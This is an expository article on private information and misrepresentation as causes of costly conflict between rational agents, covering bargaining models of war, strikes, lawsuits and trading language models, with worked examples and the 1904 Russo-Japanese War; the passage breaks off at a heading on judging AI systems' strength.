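# Private information and misrepresentation as causes of conflict between rational agents

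## Why costly conflict between rational agents needs explaining

In economics and international relations, private information is something that one party to a dispute knows about itself and the other cannot observe, such as the quality of its army or how much it would give up to avoid a fight. Misrepresentation is any statement, silence or act meant to give a false picture of such facts. Together they are a standard explanation for why two parties sometimes fight even though both lose by fighting. Political scientists developed this explanation for wars between states, and economists use similar ones for strikes, lawsuits and failed sales. Researchers now apply it to AI programs that bargain with one another.

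When a war ends, the two sides hold some division of whatever they fought over, and both would have been better off agreeing to that division without the deaths and destruction. This is called ex post inefficiency. It holds however small the costs of fighting were, and even for a winner who is glad to have fought. Both sides also know beforehand that fighting will be costly, and the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, made it the central question why they don't settle first. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle.

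Many wars have other causes, such as leaders misjudging the situation or taking the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon thinks these causes matter a good deal in practice, but he sets them aside because nobody can tell how much they matter without first knowing whether clear-headed leaders who bore the full losses would also fight.

A clear-headed, or rational, agent here is one that maximises expected utility. It weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. Jesse Clifton uses this definition for advanced AI systems in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, and it fits a state, a firm or a person equally well. It does not require the agent to be kind, fair or well informed.

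An agent's capability is whatever determines its chance of winning a fight. Its resolve is how much it values the stakes compared with what it would lose by fighting. If either is private information, the other side doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak, determined or half-hearted. Game theorists call each possible version of the opponent a type.

### The bargaining range

Two agents, A and B, can divide something worth 1. If they settle, A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, win or lose. We assume for now that both are risk-neutral, so a half chance of the whole is worth as much to them as half for certain.

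A's expected payoff from fighting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA. This is A's reservation value, the worst settlement it would accept rather than fight. B's reservation value is 1 − p − cB. So A prefers a settlement to a fight when x is more than p − cA, and B prefers it when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently when x is less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range.

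The width of the bargaining range is cA + cB, the total cost of the fight. This is what the agents save by not fighting, so they have something to share whenever fighting is costly. One point inside the range gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out in *Causes of War* that this division is always better for both sides than a fight, since each gets what it would have won on average without bearing the cost.

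The terms cA and cB measure costs as a fraction of the value of the stakes. A loss of $20 is 0.2 in a dispute over $100 and 0.02 in a dispute over $1,000. High resolve means a low c. Two states that see little to gain from beating each other have a high c even if neither expects much damage.

Fearon illustrates the range with two people, A and B, dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. The fight is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither will accept less than $30. Both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, which in whole dollars runs from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. If they fight anyway and A wins, A ends with $80 and B loses $20. If B had handed over the money instead, A would have had $100 and B would have lost nothing. B would never have agreed to that in advance,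 but would have agreed to $50 each.

Changing the odds still leaves a range of settlements that both sides would accept instead of fighting. If A wins four times out of five, the fight is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so A's share in a settlement can lie anywhere between $60 and $100. The range has moved in A's favour but is still $40 wide. With more lopsided odds it narrows, because A cannot get more than the full $100. An imbalance of power therefore explains why one side gets more, but not why the two sides fight.

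### What the result depends on

The argument assumes that there is one true probability that A would win, that neither agent is risk-seeking, and that the stakes are divisible.

The agents need to know that a true probability exists, but not what it is. Without that shared knowledge, each works out its limit from its own guess. If both people in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. The range still exists at the true odds, but they cannot see it. Fearon adds that rational agents in this position should realise that their estimates cannot both be right, so their disagreement also needs explaining.

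A taste for risk can leave agents with no division that both prefer to fighting. If they value a share at its square, half the money is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it. The fight is still worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each, but each now needs a sure share of about 55 percent to match that, and they cannot both have it. Caution widens the range of acceptable divisions. Agents who value a share at its square root would take as little as $9 for certain over the same fight, so the range stretches from $9 to $91. Fearon compares the risk-loving leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

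Indivisible stakes can also leave no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. If the prize is a throne, whoever goes without it gets nothing and would rather fight, which is worth $30. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much. Disputes between states usually involve many issues, and one side can compensate the other with money or with concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate building contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and the candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years. Convention and domestic politics, rather than the nature of the throne, ruled that out.

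Powell goes further, with a correction that also covers risk-loving agents. Whatever the odds of a fight, both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no cost of fighting. Tossing a coin for the $100 is worth 0.5 to each of the gamblers above, against 0.3 for the fight. A coin toss can also decide who gets a throne, so some agreement beats fighting even when the stakes are indivisible. But the loser of the toss may refuse to accept the result and fight. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves the parties to a contract dispute the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. On his account, indivisible stakes are a problem of keeping promises. That seems right for agents who will accept a lottery, though Baliga and Sjöström note that pride or ideology can rule that out too.

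Fighting must also be costly to the agents themselves. Clifton considers agents that want to harm their opponent for its own sake, or that would rather punish forever than accept a settlement they dislike. For such agents, a fight may not be a loss. He thinks the pure cases are unlikely, but milder spite still offsets part of the cost of fighting and so narrows the bargaining range.

### Two explanations that do not explain

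Some familiar accounts of war do not explain why rational agents would fight when a bargaining range exists. One is that each side expected to gain. Suppose the $100 belongs to nobody yet. Both people expect to gain $30 by fighting for it, but they would each gain $50 by splitting it. An expected gain shows only that fighting is better than doing nothing, and rational agents can also settle. To explain the fight, one would have to show that both sides preferred it to every available settlement, which cannot happen under the assumptions above.

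The other explanation is that nobody could stop them. Kenneth Waltz, whose work shaped the realist school in international relations, argued that wars occur because there is no authority above states to prevent them. The lack of such an authority makes fighting possible, but states are also free to settle, and Fearon asks why an agent would fight when settling is less wasteful. He answers that the lack of an authority matters in a narrower way, when it leaves the parties unable to rely on each other's promises.

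### The causes that remain

An adequate explanation must identify what prevents the agents from finding or agreeing on a settlement in the range. Private information can do this. If A does not know B's reservation value, A does not know where the range ends and may ask for too much. Ignorance alone is not sufficient, since A could ask B, so the explanation must also include B's incentive to answer falsely. Fearon treats private information and the incentive to misrepresent it as a single cause.

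His other main cause is the inability to commit. A state that is growing stronger may want to promise its neighbour not to exploit its strength later, but it will have every reason to break that promise, so the neighbour may prefer to fight now even though neither side is hiding anything. Clifton keeps both causes and adds indivisible stakes (where the agents cannot randomise) and coordination failures. Coordination fails when several settlements would do and each side holds out for a different one. For example, two agents who each irrevocably commit to taking $60 of the $100 will fight, though either would have accepted $50.

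In some models, coordination can fail even without private information. In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, a union and a firm are both fully rational and fully informed, but the union may still strike for several periods before it signs a contract. The strike is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its plan alone. Powell is unconvinced by such accounts and asks why rational parties would end up in the wasteful equilibrium when a peaceful one is also available.

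In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell also doubts explanations based on private information. He observes that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, by which time each side should have a fair idea of the other's strength and determination. On his reading, Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted and concluding that it could not live with those aims. He calls the shift of attention to commitment a research "bet", and he allows that uncertainty may well explain how fighting starts. His objection therefore applies mostly to private information as an account of long wars, and largely doesn't affect the theory's strongest part, its account of why bargaining first breaks down.

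### Strikes, lawsuits and trading programs

The same derivation applies to conflicts other than war. Economists met the puzzle in labour disputes, where it is called the Hicks paradox, after the economist John Hicks. John Kennan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007), explains that strikes are hard to account for in theory because, if a theory could predict when a strike would occur and how it would end, the employer and the union could agree on that ending in advance and avoid the cost of the strike. In *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, Cramton and Tracy (2003) look for the explanation in the firm's private knowledge of how much the workforce is worth to it. A profitable firm has reason to claim that it cannot afford higher wages, so the union cannot simply believe that claim.

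A lawsuit can have the same numbers as the $100 example. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100 with an even chance of winning, and each side would pay $20 in legal fees. On average, the plaintiff would gain $30 from a trial and the defendant would lose $70, so both would be better off with any settlement between $30 and $70. Gong and McAfee (2000) note that equally informed parties would settle for this reason, but that many disputes still go to trial. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, had already modelled how unequal information can keep the parties from settling. Fearon describes his analysis of war as exactly parallel to this work on pretrial bargaining.

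Two trading programs waste value when they fail to make a sale that would benefit both. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), two language models, a buyer and a seller, exchange offers over a single item. The buyer has a highest price it will pay, the seller has a lowest price it will take, and neither sees the other's limit. If the buyer's limit is $70 and the seller's is $40, any price in between leaves both better off, and their combined gain is $30. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tells each program that failing to trade earns 0, that there is no extra reward for agreement or fairness, and that the limits are drawn independently at random between 20 and 100.

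That last detail is a difference from war. When fighting is costly, there is always a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. In a trade, if the two limits are drawn independently from the same interval, the seller's limit is above the buyer's half the time, and walking away then loses nothing. In the markets that *Who Should Know What?* reports, though, the buyer's limit was always higher, so every failed negotiation lost a gain that both programs could have shared. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the reasoning from such missed trades to costly and avoidable conflict between AI agents that are unsure of one another's capabilities and objectives.

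## Hidden preferences: how much to demand when the other side's limit is unknown

A bargaining range is of little use to A if A does not know where it ends. B would concede at most p + cB, and cB depends on preferences that only B knows. Suppose for now that both agents agree on p, so that A is unsure about what B wants but not about how strong B is.

Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Several parts of this function can be private. Two of them, the value of the stakes and the damage B expects from a fight, together make up cB, so A can treat them as one unknown.

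B may also have an outside option unknown to A, such as another buyer for what B is selling. A good outside option, spite, or a taste for gambling raises the minimum B will accept, while caution lowers it. Patience, meaning how much B values a settlement next month compared with the same settlement today, matters only when bargaining takes time.

A may not even know which outcomes B likes. In the standard model both agents want as much as possible of the same thing, but in a dispute over policy B might be content with something close to A's own proposal. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* finds that under this kind of uncertainty, contrary to the usual results, war is sometimes unavoidable and talk alone can bring about peace. Talk normally achieves nothing because B would exaggerate.

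### The best demand

In Fearon's model, A demands a share x and B either accepts or fights. Accepting gives B 1 − x and fighting gives it 1 − p − cB, where p is A's chance of winning and cB is B's cost of fighting. B therefore fights if cB is less than d = x − p, the amount A demands beyond its chance of winning.

If A knew cB, it would set its demand d equal to cB, which B would be just willing to accept, so there would be no fight. When A does not know cB, a larger demand gives A more if B accepts but is also more likely to make B fight. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, credit Powell with naming this the risk-return trade-off.

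To find the best demand, suppose A thinks that B's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and C. The chance that it is less than d, and so the chance of a fight, is d/C. A gets p − cA if they fight and p + d if they settle, so its expected payoff is

(d/C)(p − cA) + (1 − d/C)(p + d) = p + d − d(d + cA)/C.

Now let A raise its demand by 0.01. It gains 0.01 if B still accepts, which has a chance of about 1 − d/C. But there is an extra chance of 0.01/C that B now fights when it would have accepted before, and A then loses the difference between settling and fighting, which is d + cA. The gain and the loss balance when C − d = d + cA. A's best choice is therefore

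d = (C − cA)/2.

Suppose the odds are even, fighting costs A 0.1, and it costs B anything up to 0.4. Then d is 0.15 and A demands 0.65. B fights if its cost is below 0.15, and the chance of that is 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 percent. A therefore expects 0.375 × 0.40 + 0.625 × 0.65, or about 0.556. If A demanded only 0.5, B would accept whatever its cost, and A would get 0.5 for certain. In a dispute over $100, A accepts a 37.5 percent risk of a fight to raise its average payoff from $50 to about $55.60.

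A seller who names a single price has a similar problem. Suppose an item is worth $40 to the seller, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from $20 to $100. The seller's best price is $70, but half of the buyers willing to pay more than $40 would refuse it.

### When the risk disappears

The table shows how the result changes with A's cost and B's highest possible cost. The odds are even throughout.

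| A's cost (cA) | Highest possible cost to B (C) | A's best demand | Chance of a fight | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 25% | 0.525 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.506 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.513 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |

There is no risk of a fight when cA is at least as large as C. A would then lose so much from a fight, and gain so little from a tougher demand, that it asks for exactly p. As C grows, the chance of a fight rises towards one half but never reaches it unless fighting costs A nothing.

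Fearon proves more generally that, for a broad family of probability distributions, A's best demand carries some risk of war whenever A's cost of fighting is small enough. Powell (2006) likewise writes that the best offer usually carries some risk of rejection and war.

The risk also depends on how determined B might be. In the main example, if A learned that B's cost was at least 0.15, A would still demand 0.65, but B would be sure to accept.

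The trade-off is easiest to see when B is either determined, with a low cost of fighting cL, or half-hearted, with a high cost cH. A can demand p + cL, which both types accept, or p + cH, which only the half-hearted type accepts. If q is the chance that B is determined, the larger demand is better for A when q is less than (cH − cL)/(cH + cA). If the two sides are equally likely to win a war (p = 0.5), fighting costs B either 0.1 or 0.3, and it costs A 0.1, this threshold is one half. A therefore demands 0.8 instead of 0.6 whenever it thinks B is more likely to be half-hearted than determined, and B may reject that demand almost half the time.

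### A correct calculation on missing information

Suppose that A demands 0.65 and B's cost turns out to be 0.12. B fights, although it would have accepted a demand of 0.62. A would have done better to ask for less, but it could not tell this B from one with a cost of 0.3. Across all the opponents A might have been facing, 0.65 was the best demand, even though it carried some risk of a fight.

Writers on war often call this miscalculation. Fearon's examples include the Korean War, in which North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend the South and the United States then misjudged whether China would defend the North. A state can miscalculate in this sense without blundering, because it may have reasoned correctly but lacked information. The outbreak of war doesn't show whether a state reasoned well, since either a sensible gamble or a foolish one can lead to it.

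The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that states that agree on their relative strength are very unlikely to fight. Fearon uses this model to show that such agreement does not guarantee peace, since A and B agree exactly on p and still fight more than a third of the time.

Bias is different, because a biased agent would do better with other beliefs. Suppose B's cost lies between 0 and 0.4, but A overestimates B's reluctance to fight and thinks the cost could be as high as 0.6. A then demands 0.75, the chance of a fight rises to 62.5 percent, and A's expected payoff falls from 0.556 to 0.531. If A instead thinks the cost cannot exceed 0.2, it demands 0.55. Its expected payoff is again 0.531, but the chance of a fight falls to 12.5 percent. Misperception can therefore make a fight more or less likely, so correcting an agent's mistakes will not always make it more peaceful.

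An agent can also have accurate beliefs and reason badly from them. For example, it might demand the most that the average opponent would accept, forgetting its own cost of fighting. In the main example, A would then demand 0.70, which leads to a fight half the time and gives A 0.55 on average, slightly less than the best demand does. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) presents the average opponent's limit as A's best demand and concludes that war and peace are equally likely. When B's cost is uniformly distributed, that is right only if fighting costs A nothing.

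Gartzke's larger argument does not depend on even odds. He compares a rational leader to an archer whose aim is right on average, although single arrows miss. A's demand already reflects everything A knows about B, so whether a particular case ends in war or peace depends on something A could not know. Statisticians use "error term" for the part of an outcome that their known variables do not explain, and Gartzke places war there. A historian studying one crisis may therefore find nothing that the participants could have used to foresee the outcome.

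He goes too far, though, when he says that rational bargaining cancels the effect of every known factor. In this model, both agents know cA and A adjusts its demand to it, yet the chance of a fight still falls from one half to zero as cA rises. An observer could therefore tell which kinds of crisis are more likely to end in war, even without being able to predict which particular crises will.

### A split that B would always accept

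A could have avoided the fight by demanding exactly p, which any B that loses something by fighting would accept. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, call uncertainty about costs "relatively benign" in peace negotiations, because some ways of bargaining never lead to war when only costs are private. Uncertainty about strength is harder to handle because A may not know which split matches the odds.

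The conflict in the main example therefore arises because A wants more than p but does not know how much more B would concede. By demanding 0.65 instead of 0.5, A gains 0.056 on average and B loses 0.122. The difference, 0.066, is the average amount that fighting destroys. The gamble is worth taking for A, though wasteful for the pair, because A does not bear most of this loss. If A also gave weight to B's losses, it would demand less.

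Demanding p guarantees peace only if A can rule out that B is very spiteful or very fond of risk, since such an opponent might refuse even an equal division when each side is equally likely to win.

### What happens when the bargaining can continue

Negotiators rarely have to choose between accepting a single demand and going to war, but in Fearon's model, refusing the demand starts the war. Leventoğlu and Tarar think this rule builds the risk of war into the model. They cite the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and demanded all of the French Congo in return for accepting French control of Morocco. After several offers and counteroffers, Germany settled for considerably less, without a war.

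Letting A improve its offer after a refusal does not remove the risk. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, analyse a game in which A can keep making new offers as long as B neither accepts nor fights. The outcome is the same as with a single final demand. If B expected A to soften after a refusal, even a B with a high cost of fighting would refuse the opening demand and wait. A would then learn nothing about B's cost from the refusal and would have no reason to soften. Haggling over a sale works differently, because buyers who value the item highly lose more by waiting and so accept a high price early. In a dispute where only the cost of fighting is private, every type of B values a given settlement equally.

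Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, find that A gains nothing from being able to raise its demand after B accepts, even though accepting reveals that B's cost is high. With two types, the risky demand is already the most that the half-hearted type would concede, so learning that B is half-hearted doesn't change what A should ask for. They do find that B's position is weaker when A can keep bargaining after a refusal while B has to wait before it can fight. This effect fades as both sides become more patient.

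Counteroffers from B can matter more. In Fey and Kenkel's version, the agents take turns making offers, and a settlement keeps only a fraction δ of its value after each round of delay. A opens by demanding the smaller of its usual best demand and 1/(1 + δ). In the main example, A still demands 0.65 when δ is 0.5. When δ is 0.9, it demands only about 0.53, and the chance of a fight falls from 37.5 percent to about 7 percent. But if A's chance of winning were 0.3 instead of 0.5, its usual demand would be 0.45, and counteroffers would make no difference because 1/(1 + δ) is always more than one half.

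Leventoğlu and Tarar find that the risk can disappear completely. In their model, B would rather fight than live with the present division for good. Suppose B has 0.1 now, a fight is worth 0.4 to it, and it expects to get 0.6 in the next round by making a counteroffer. B then turns down a poor offer and waits if it values each round at least 0.6 times as much as the one before. A less patient B fights at once. B may be less patient because its leader expects to lose power soon or because messages travel slowly.

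B's patience allows equilibria with no risk of war, but the model also has equilibria in which a patient but determined B still fights. Leventoğlu and Tarar argue that the peaceful ones are more plausible, because a patient B will wait if it expects even a small share of the gains from avoiding war. That seems reasonable, but it depends on what B expects from the next round, which the rules of the game do not settle. Leventoğlu and Tarar's agents keep enjoying the present division while they talk, so delay itself wastes nothing. This partly explains why their results differ from Fey and Kenkel's.

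Fey and Kenkel examined 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007 and found that those with an ultimatum were no more likely to end in war than those without one. They had predicted this, reasoning that a state free to choose how it bargains will pick an ultimatum or another method with the same result. The finding fits their theory but is weak support, since many other theories would also predict no relationship between ultimatums and war.

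When B has options besides accepting or fighting, a B that is privately more willing to fight can be less likely to end up at war. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* identifies conditions under which this happens when B can also choose responses such as sanctions, airstrikes and cyberattacks. If B can only accept or fight, a more determined B is always at least as likely to fight as a less determined one.

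## Hidden strength: how both sides can expect to win

So far A and B have agreed on p, A's chance of winning a fight. In practice each may know things about its own forces, plans or allies that the other does not, so their estimates of p may differ. Blainey thought this was the usual cause of war, writing that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted in Fearon). Political scientists call it mutual optimism when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.

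In the $100 example, two people who were both certain of winning could not settle. More generally, if A puts its chance of winning at a and B puts its chance at b, A wants at least a − cA and B wants at least b − cB. There is no bargaining range when these minimums add up to more than 1, or equivalently when the excess confidence, a + b − 1, is greater than cA + cB.

If two sides are dividing a prize worth 1, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, they can still settle when each gives itself a 55 percent chance of winning, because each wants at least 0.45 and the demands total 0.9. At 70 percent, each wants at least 0.6, and the total of 1.2 exceeds the prize. Neither side has to be overwhelmingly confident for a settlement to be impossible, and one may even expect to lose. If one side gives itself a 45 percent chance and the other gives itself 80 percent, they want at least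 0.35 and 0.7, which total 1.05.

Fearon lists three possible sources of such conflicting estimates. Leaders may believe their own nationalist rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. Analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. One side may also know something that the other does not. Blainey blamed "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", so his is not a rationalist explanation, although many writers have treated it as one.

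### Why rational agents should not agree to disagree

If both agents are fully rational, only private information can explain why they disagree. This argument comes from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Robert Aumann. It assumes a common prior, meaning that before learning anything privately, both agents gave the same probability to every possible state of the world. Each then revises its probabilities correctly as information comes in, so two agents with the same information must reach the same estimate.

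Aumann added the condition that the estimates are common knowledge, which means that each agent knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end. He proved that the two estimates must then be equal, because each agent's estimate gives the other agent evidence. If A has a good report on its own army and then learns that B is just as confident, A should conclude that B probably has a good report too, and lower its estimate. B should do the same.

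Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree, they bet on who has the higher number, and each pays a small fee to play. A 4 looks worth betting on, because it beats three of the six numbers and loses to only two. But Bob reasons the same way, so he will agree only if he has at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can then only tie or lose. She should therefore bet only on a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out, and the same reasoning then rules out betting on a 5 for both of them. That leaves the 6, which can only tie with another 6 and lose the fee, so neither of them ever bets.

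Their main theorem applies the same reasoning to war. It assumes that either side can stop a war by choosing a settlement, and that both can see when they are about to fight. The terms of the settlement may depend on the facts, such as the true balance of strength, but not on who backed down. If there were circumstances in which both sides chose war, A's average chance of winning across them would have to be at least its average share in the settlement plus its cost of fighting, since otherwise A would have settled. The same would be true of B. The two sides' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares, so adding the two conditions would make 1 at least 1 plus the costs of both sides. That is impossible, so there are no circumstances in which both sides choose war.

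### A weak or a strong opponent

Hidden strength can still lead to a fight when A makes a demand and B can answer it with war. Suppose A would beat a weak B seven times out of ten (p = 0.7) but a strong B two times out of ten (p = 0.2). B knows its own strength, but A thinks B is strong with probability q. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The most B will concede is p + cB, where cB is B's loss from fighting, so a weak B will concede up to 0.8 and a strong B up to 0.3.

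A can therefore demand 0.3, which B always accepts, or 0.8, which a strong B fights. Anything in between is worse than 0.8, because a strong B would still refuse it and a weak B would have conceded more. A fight with a strong B gives A 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 on average, so the expected payoff from demanding 0.8 is

0.8(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.8 − 0.7q.

This is more than 0.3 whenever q is below 5/7, or about 71 percent. By making the larger demand, A risks losing 0.2 for a chance of gaining 0.5, so it will gamble even when B is more likely to be strong than weak.

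| Chance that B is strong (q) | A's estimate of its chance of winning | Value of a fight to A | A's payoff from demanding 0.8 | A's best demand | Chance of a fight | Shares for A that A and a strong B both prefer to a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 30% | none |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 50% | none |
| 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.345 | 0.8 | 65% | 0.275 to 0.3 |
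| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0% | 0.2 to 0.3 |

When only B's cost was private, A could avoid any fight by demanding exactly its chance of winning, but here A does not know that chance. If q is one half, A's chance of winning is 0.45 on average, but a strong B would fight over a demand of 0.45. A demand of 0.3 would keep the peace, but A expects more, 0.35, from going straight to war. Fey and Ramsay prove that when strength is uncertain and the costs of war are low enough, no way of bargaining that leaves both sides free to fight can guarantee peace.

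### Is optimism to blame?

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) argue that a model of this kind proves that mutual optimism can cause war between rational agents. They call A optimistic when it thinks B is likely enough to be weak that the gamble is worth taking, which here means that q is below 5/7. They call B optimistic when it is strong. Under these definitions, war breaks out exactly when both are optimistic.

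Fey and Ramsay had already argued in 2007 that such a war has another cause. Once B refuses the demand for 0.8, A knows that B is strong, and A would rather concede than fight. A fights only because the rules do not allow another offer. If the two had a "hot line", one of them would call and they would settle.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that A may still be optimistic after a refusal if B has more than two possible types. Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. A's best opening demand is 0.85, which only the weakest B accepts. After a refusal, A knows B is either moderate or strong. If A could then make one last demand, it would gamble again, because asking for 0.6 would give it 0.375 on average, while the safe demand would give it only 0.35. This answers the point about A's beliefs, though a weak B that expected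 a second, softer demand might refuse the first one too.

They also add the hot line to the model, so that A can cancel the war and make a new offer whenever B chooses to fight. War then never happens, but A concedes nothing, because B cannot attack without A's consent. They find the same flaw in the 2007 theorem. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and a fight costs each 0.25, so that fighting is worth 0.25 to B. If the settlement gives B only 0.2, B would rather fight, and both sides know it. Under the theorem's rules, A can still choose the settlement and B must accept it, so the peace does not depend on what either side knows.

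The comparison with betting fails for a similar reason. Alice can turn down a bet and be no worse off, but a state that declines to fight may be attacked anyway. Bluffing also makes it harder to learn from an opponent's behaviour. In the dice game, nobody gains by agreeing to bet on a bad number, so Bob's agreement is reliable evidence that he has a good one. In a crisis, a weak state may act ready to fight in the hope that its opponent will give way, so A learns less from B's apparent willingness to fight than Alice learns from Bob's agreement to bet.

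Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that Slantchev and Tarar's definition is circular, because under it A is optimistic in exactly the cases where A gambles. They would instead define mutual optimism as a situation in which no settlement exists that both sides, given what they know, prefer to war. The table supports their objection. When q is 0.65, A and a strong B would both prefer a settlement giving A between 0.275 and 0.3 to fighting, but A still demands 0.8 and they fight.

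In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), Fey and Ramsay model two states that split a prize equally unless either one starts a war over it. In one example, each state is equally likely to have a new weapon, only a defence against it, or neither. The weapon wins 90 percent of the time against a state with neither, but only 30 percent against the defence, and all other fights are even. A state with the defence wins 57 percent of the time on average, so if a fight costs 5 percent of the prize's value, the state seems to do better by fighting than by taking half. But its decision matters only if the other side is not already attacking. In equilibrium every state with the weapon attacks, so an opponent that holds back does not have it. The odds against such an opponent are even, so taking half is better than fighting. Two states with the defence therefore stay at peace,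 even though each expects to win more than half the time on average.

In their other example, two states go to war even though each expects to lose by fighting an unknown opponent. One state in three has a hidden weakness, and a sound state beats a weak one 65 percent of the time. All other fights are even. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, a sound state expects only 0.45 from a fight against an unknown opponent, less than the 0.5 it already has. But if it expects every other sound state to attack, its own choice matters only against a weak state, and it expects 0.55 from that fight. So it attacks, and two sound states end up at war. Peace is also an equilibrium in this example, so the war depends on each side expecting the other to attack.

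Whether hidden strength can lead to war therefore depends on whether an agent can hold its opponent to a settlement that the opponent likes less than fighting, and on whether the agents' behaviour can change the terms. Slantchev and Tarar show that dropping either of the 2007 assumptions makes war possible if there is enough optimism. States can usually attack without their opponent's consent, so the theorem rarely rules out war between them. Fey and Ramsay never presented its assumptions as realistic, and they accept that private information can cause war in other ways. Much of the remaining dispute is about what to call optimism. Their later work shows that one optimistic side is enough to create some risk of war, so looking only for overconfidence on both sides misses some of the danger.

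### Different priors and limited reasoning

The common prior is a strong assumption. Two general staffs might read the same reports and still disagree because they started with different views about what wins wars. Exchanging secrets would not necessarily make their estimates agree. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that different priors can produce war even under the strict conditions of their theorem, but object that this account does not explain why the priors differ.

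Limited reasoning is another possible source of disagreement. Fearon finds it entirely plausible that analysts with the same facts would reach different conclusions because some cope better with complexity, but he counts this as a rival to the rationalist account. Fey and Ramsay show that their theorem still rules out war between agents who make some kinds of reasoning mistakes. Suppose a leader always receives a warning when the enemy is strong. An inattentive leader who receives no warning fails to infer that the enemy is weak. The theorem covers this kind of mistake, as well as agents who ignore bad news. It can fail if an agent rules out the true state of the world, or if an agent's sets of possibilities in different situations overlap without one containing the other.

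They also prove that any game with different priors has a strategically equivalent game in which the agents share a prior but process information imperfectly. Behaviour alone may therefore not show whether agents have different priors or process information imperfectly. Distinguishing either from private information matters more in practice, because rational agents with a common prior would agree if they could share what they know.

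### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon's main example of hidden strength is the war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. On 4 February 1904, when Japan's imperial council decided to go to war, the chief of staff put Japan's chance of winning at 50 percent if it attacked immediately. Japan was hardly overconfident, but the two sides' estimates of their own chances still added up to well over 100 percent.

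Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria during 1903. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise, but Russia made no real concessions because it thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which would divert resources they thought they needed elsewhere, but they expected Japan to settle for less.

Japan knew more than Russia did about the two sides' military strength. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russia's strengths and weaknesses in the region. It also knew how much a decade of reform, training and investment had improved its own army, which had seen little fighting. Among the European powers, only Britain, a recent ally of Japan, had a comparable understanding.

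Sharing this knowledge might have persuaded Russia to compromise, and Fearon notes that most historians think Japan would have accepted one. But Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's army. Explaining how Japan planned to win would have been more convincing, but it would have helped Russia prepare and so reduced Japan's chance of winning.

By Aumann's reasoning, Japan's refusal to back down should have made Russia less confident. But a weak Japan hoping for concessions might also have stood firm, so Russia could dismiss the refusal as a bluff. Prejudice may also have played a part. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, writes that many Russians looked down on the Japanese military, though he suggests that deliberate Japanese secrecy may have encouraged this view. The case therefore supports private information as a cause of the war, but it doesn't show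 that Russia judged its evidence well.

### Judging the strength of AI systems

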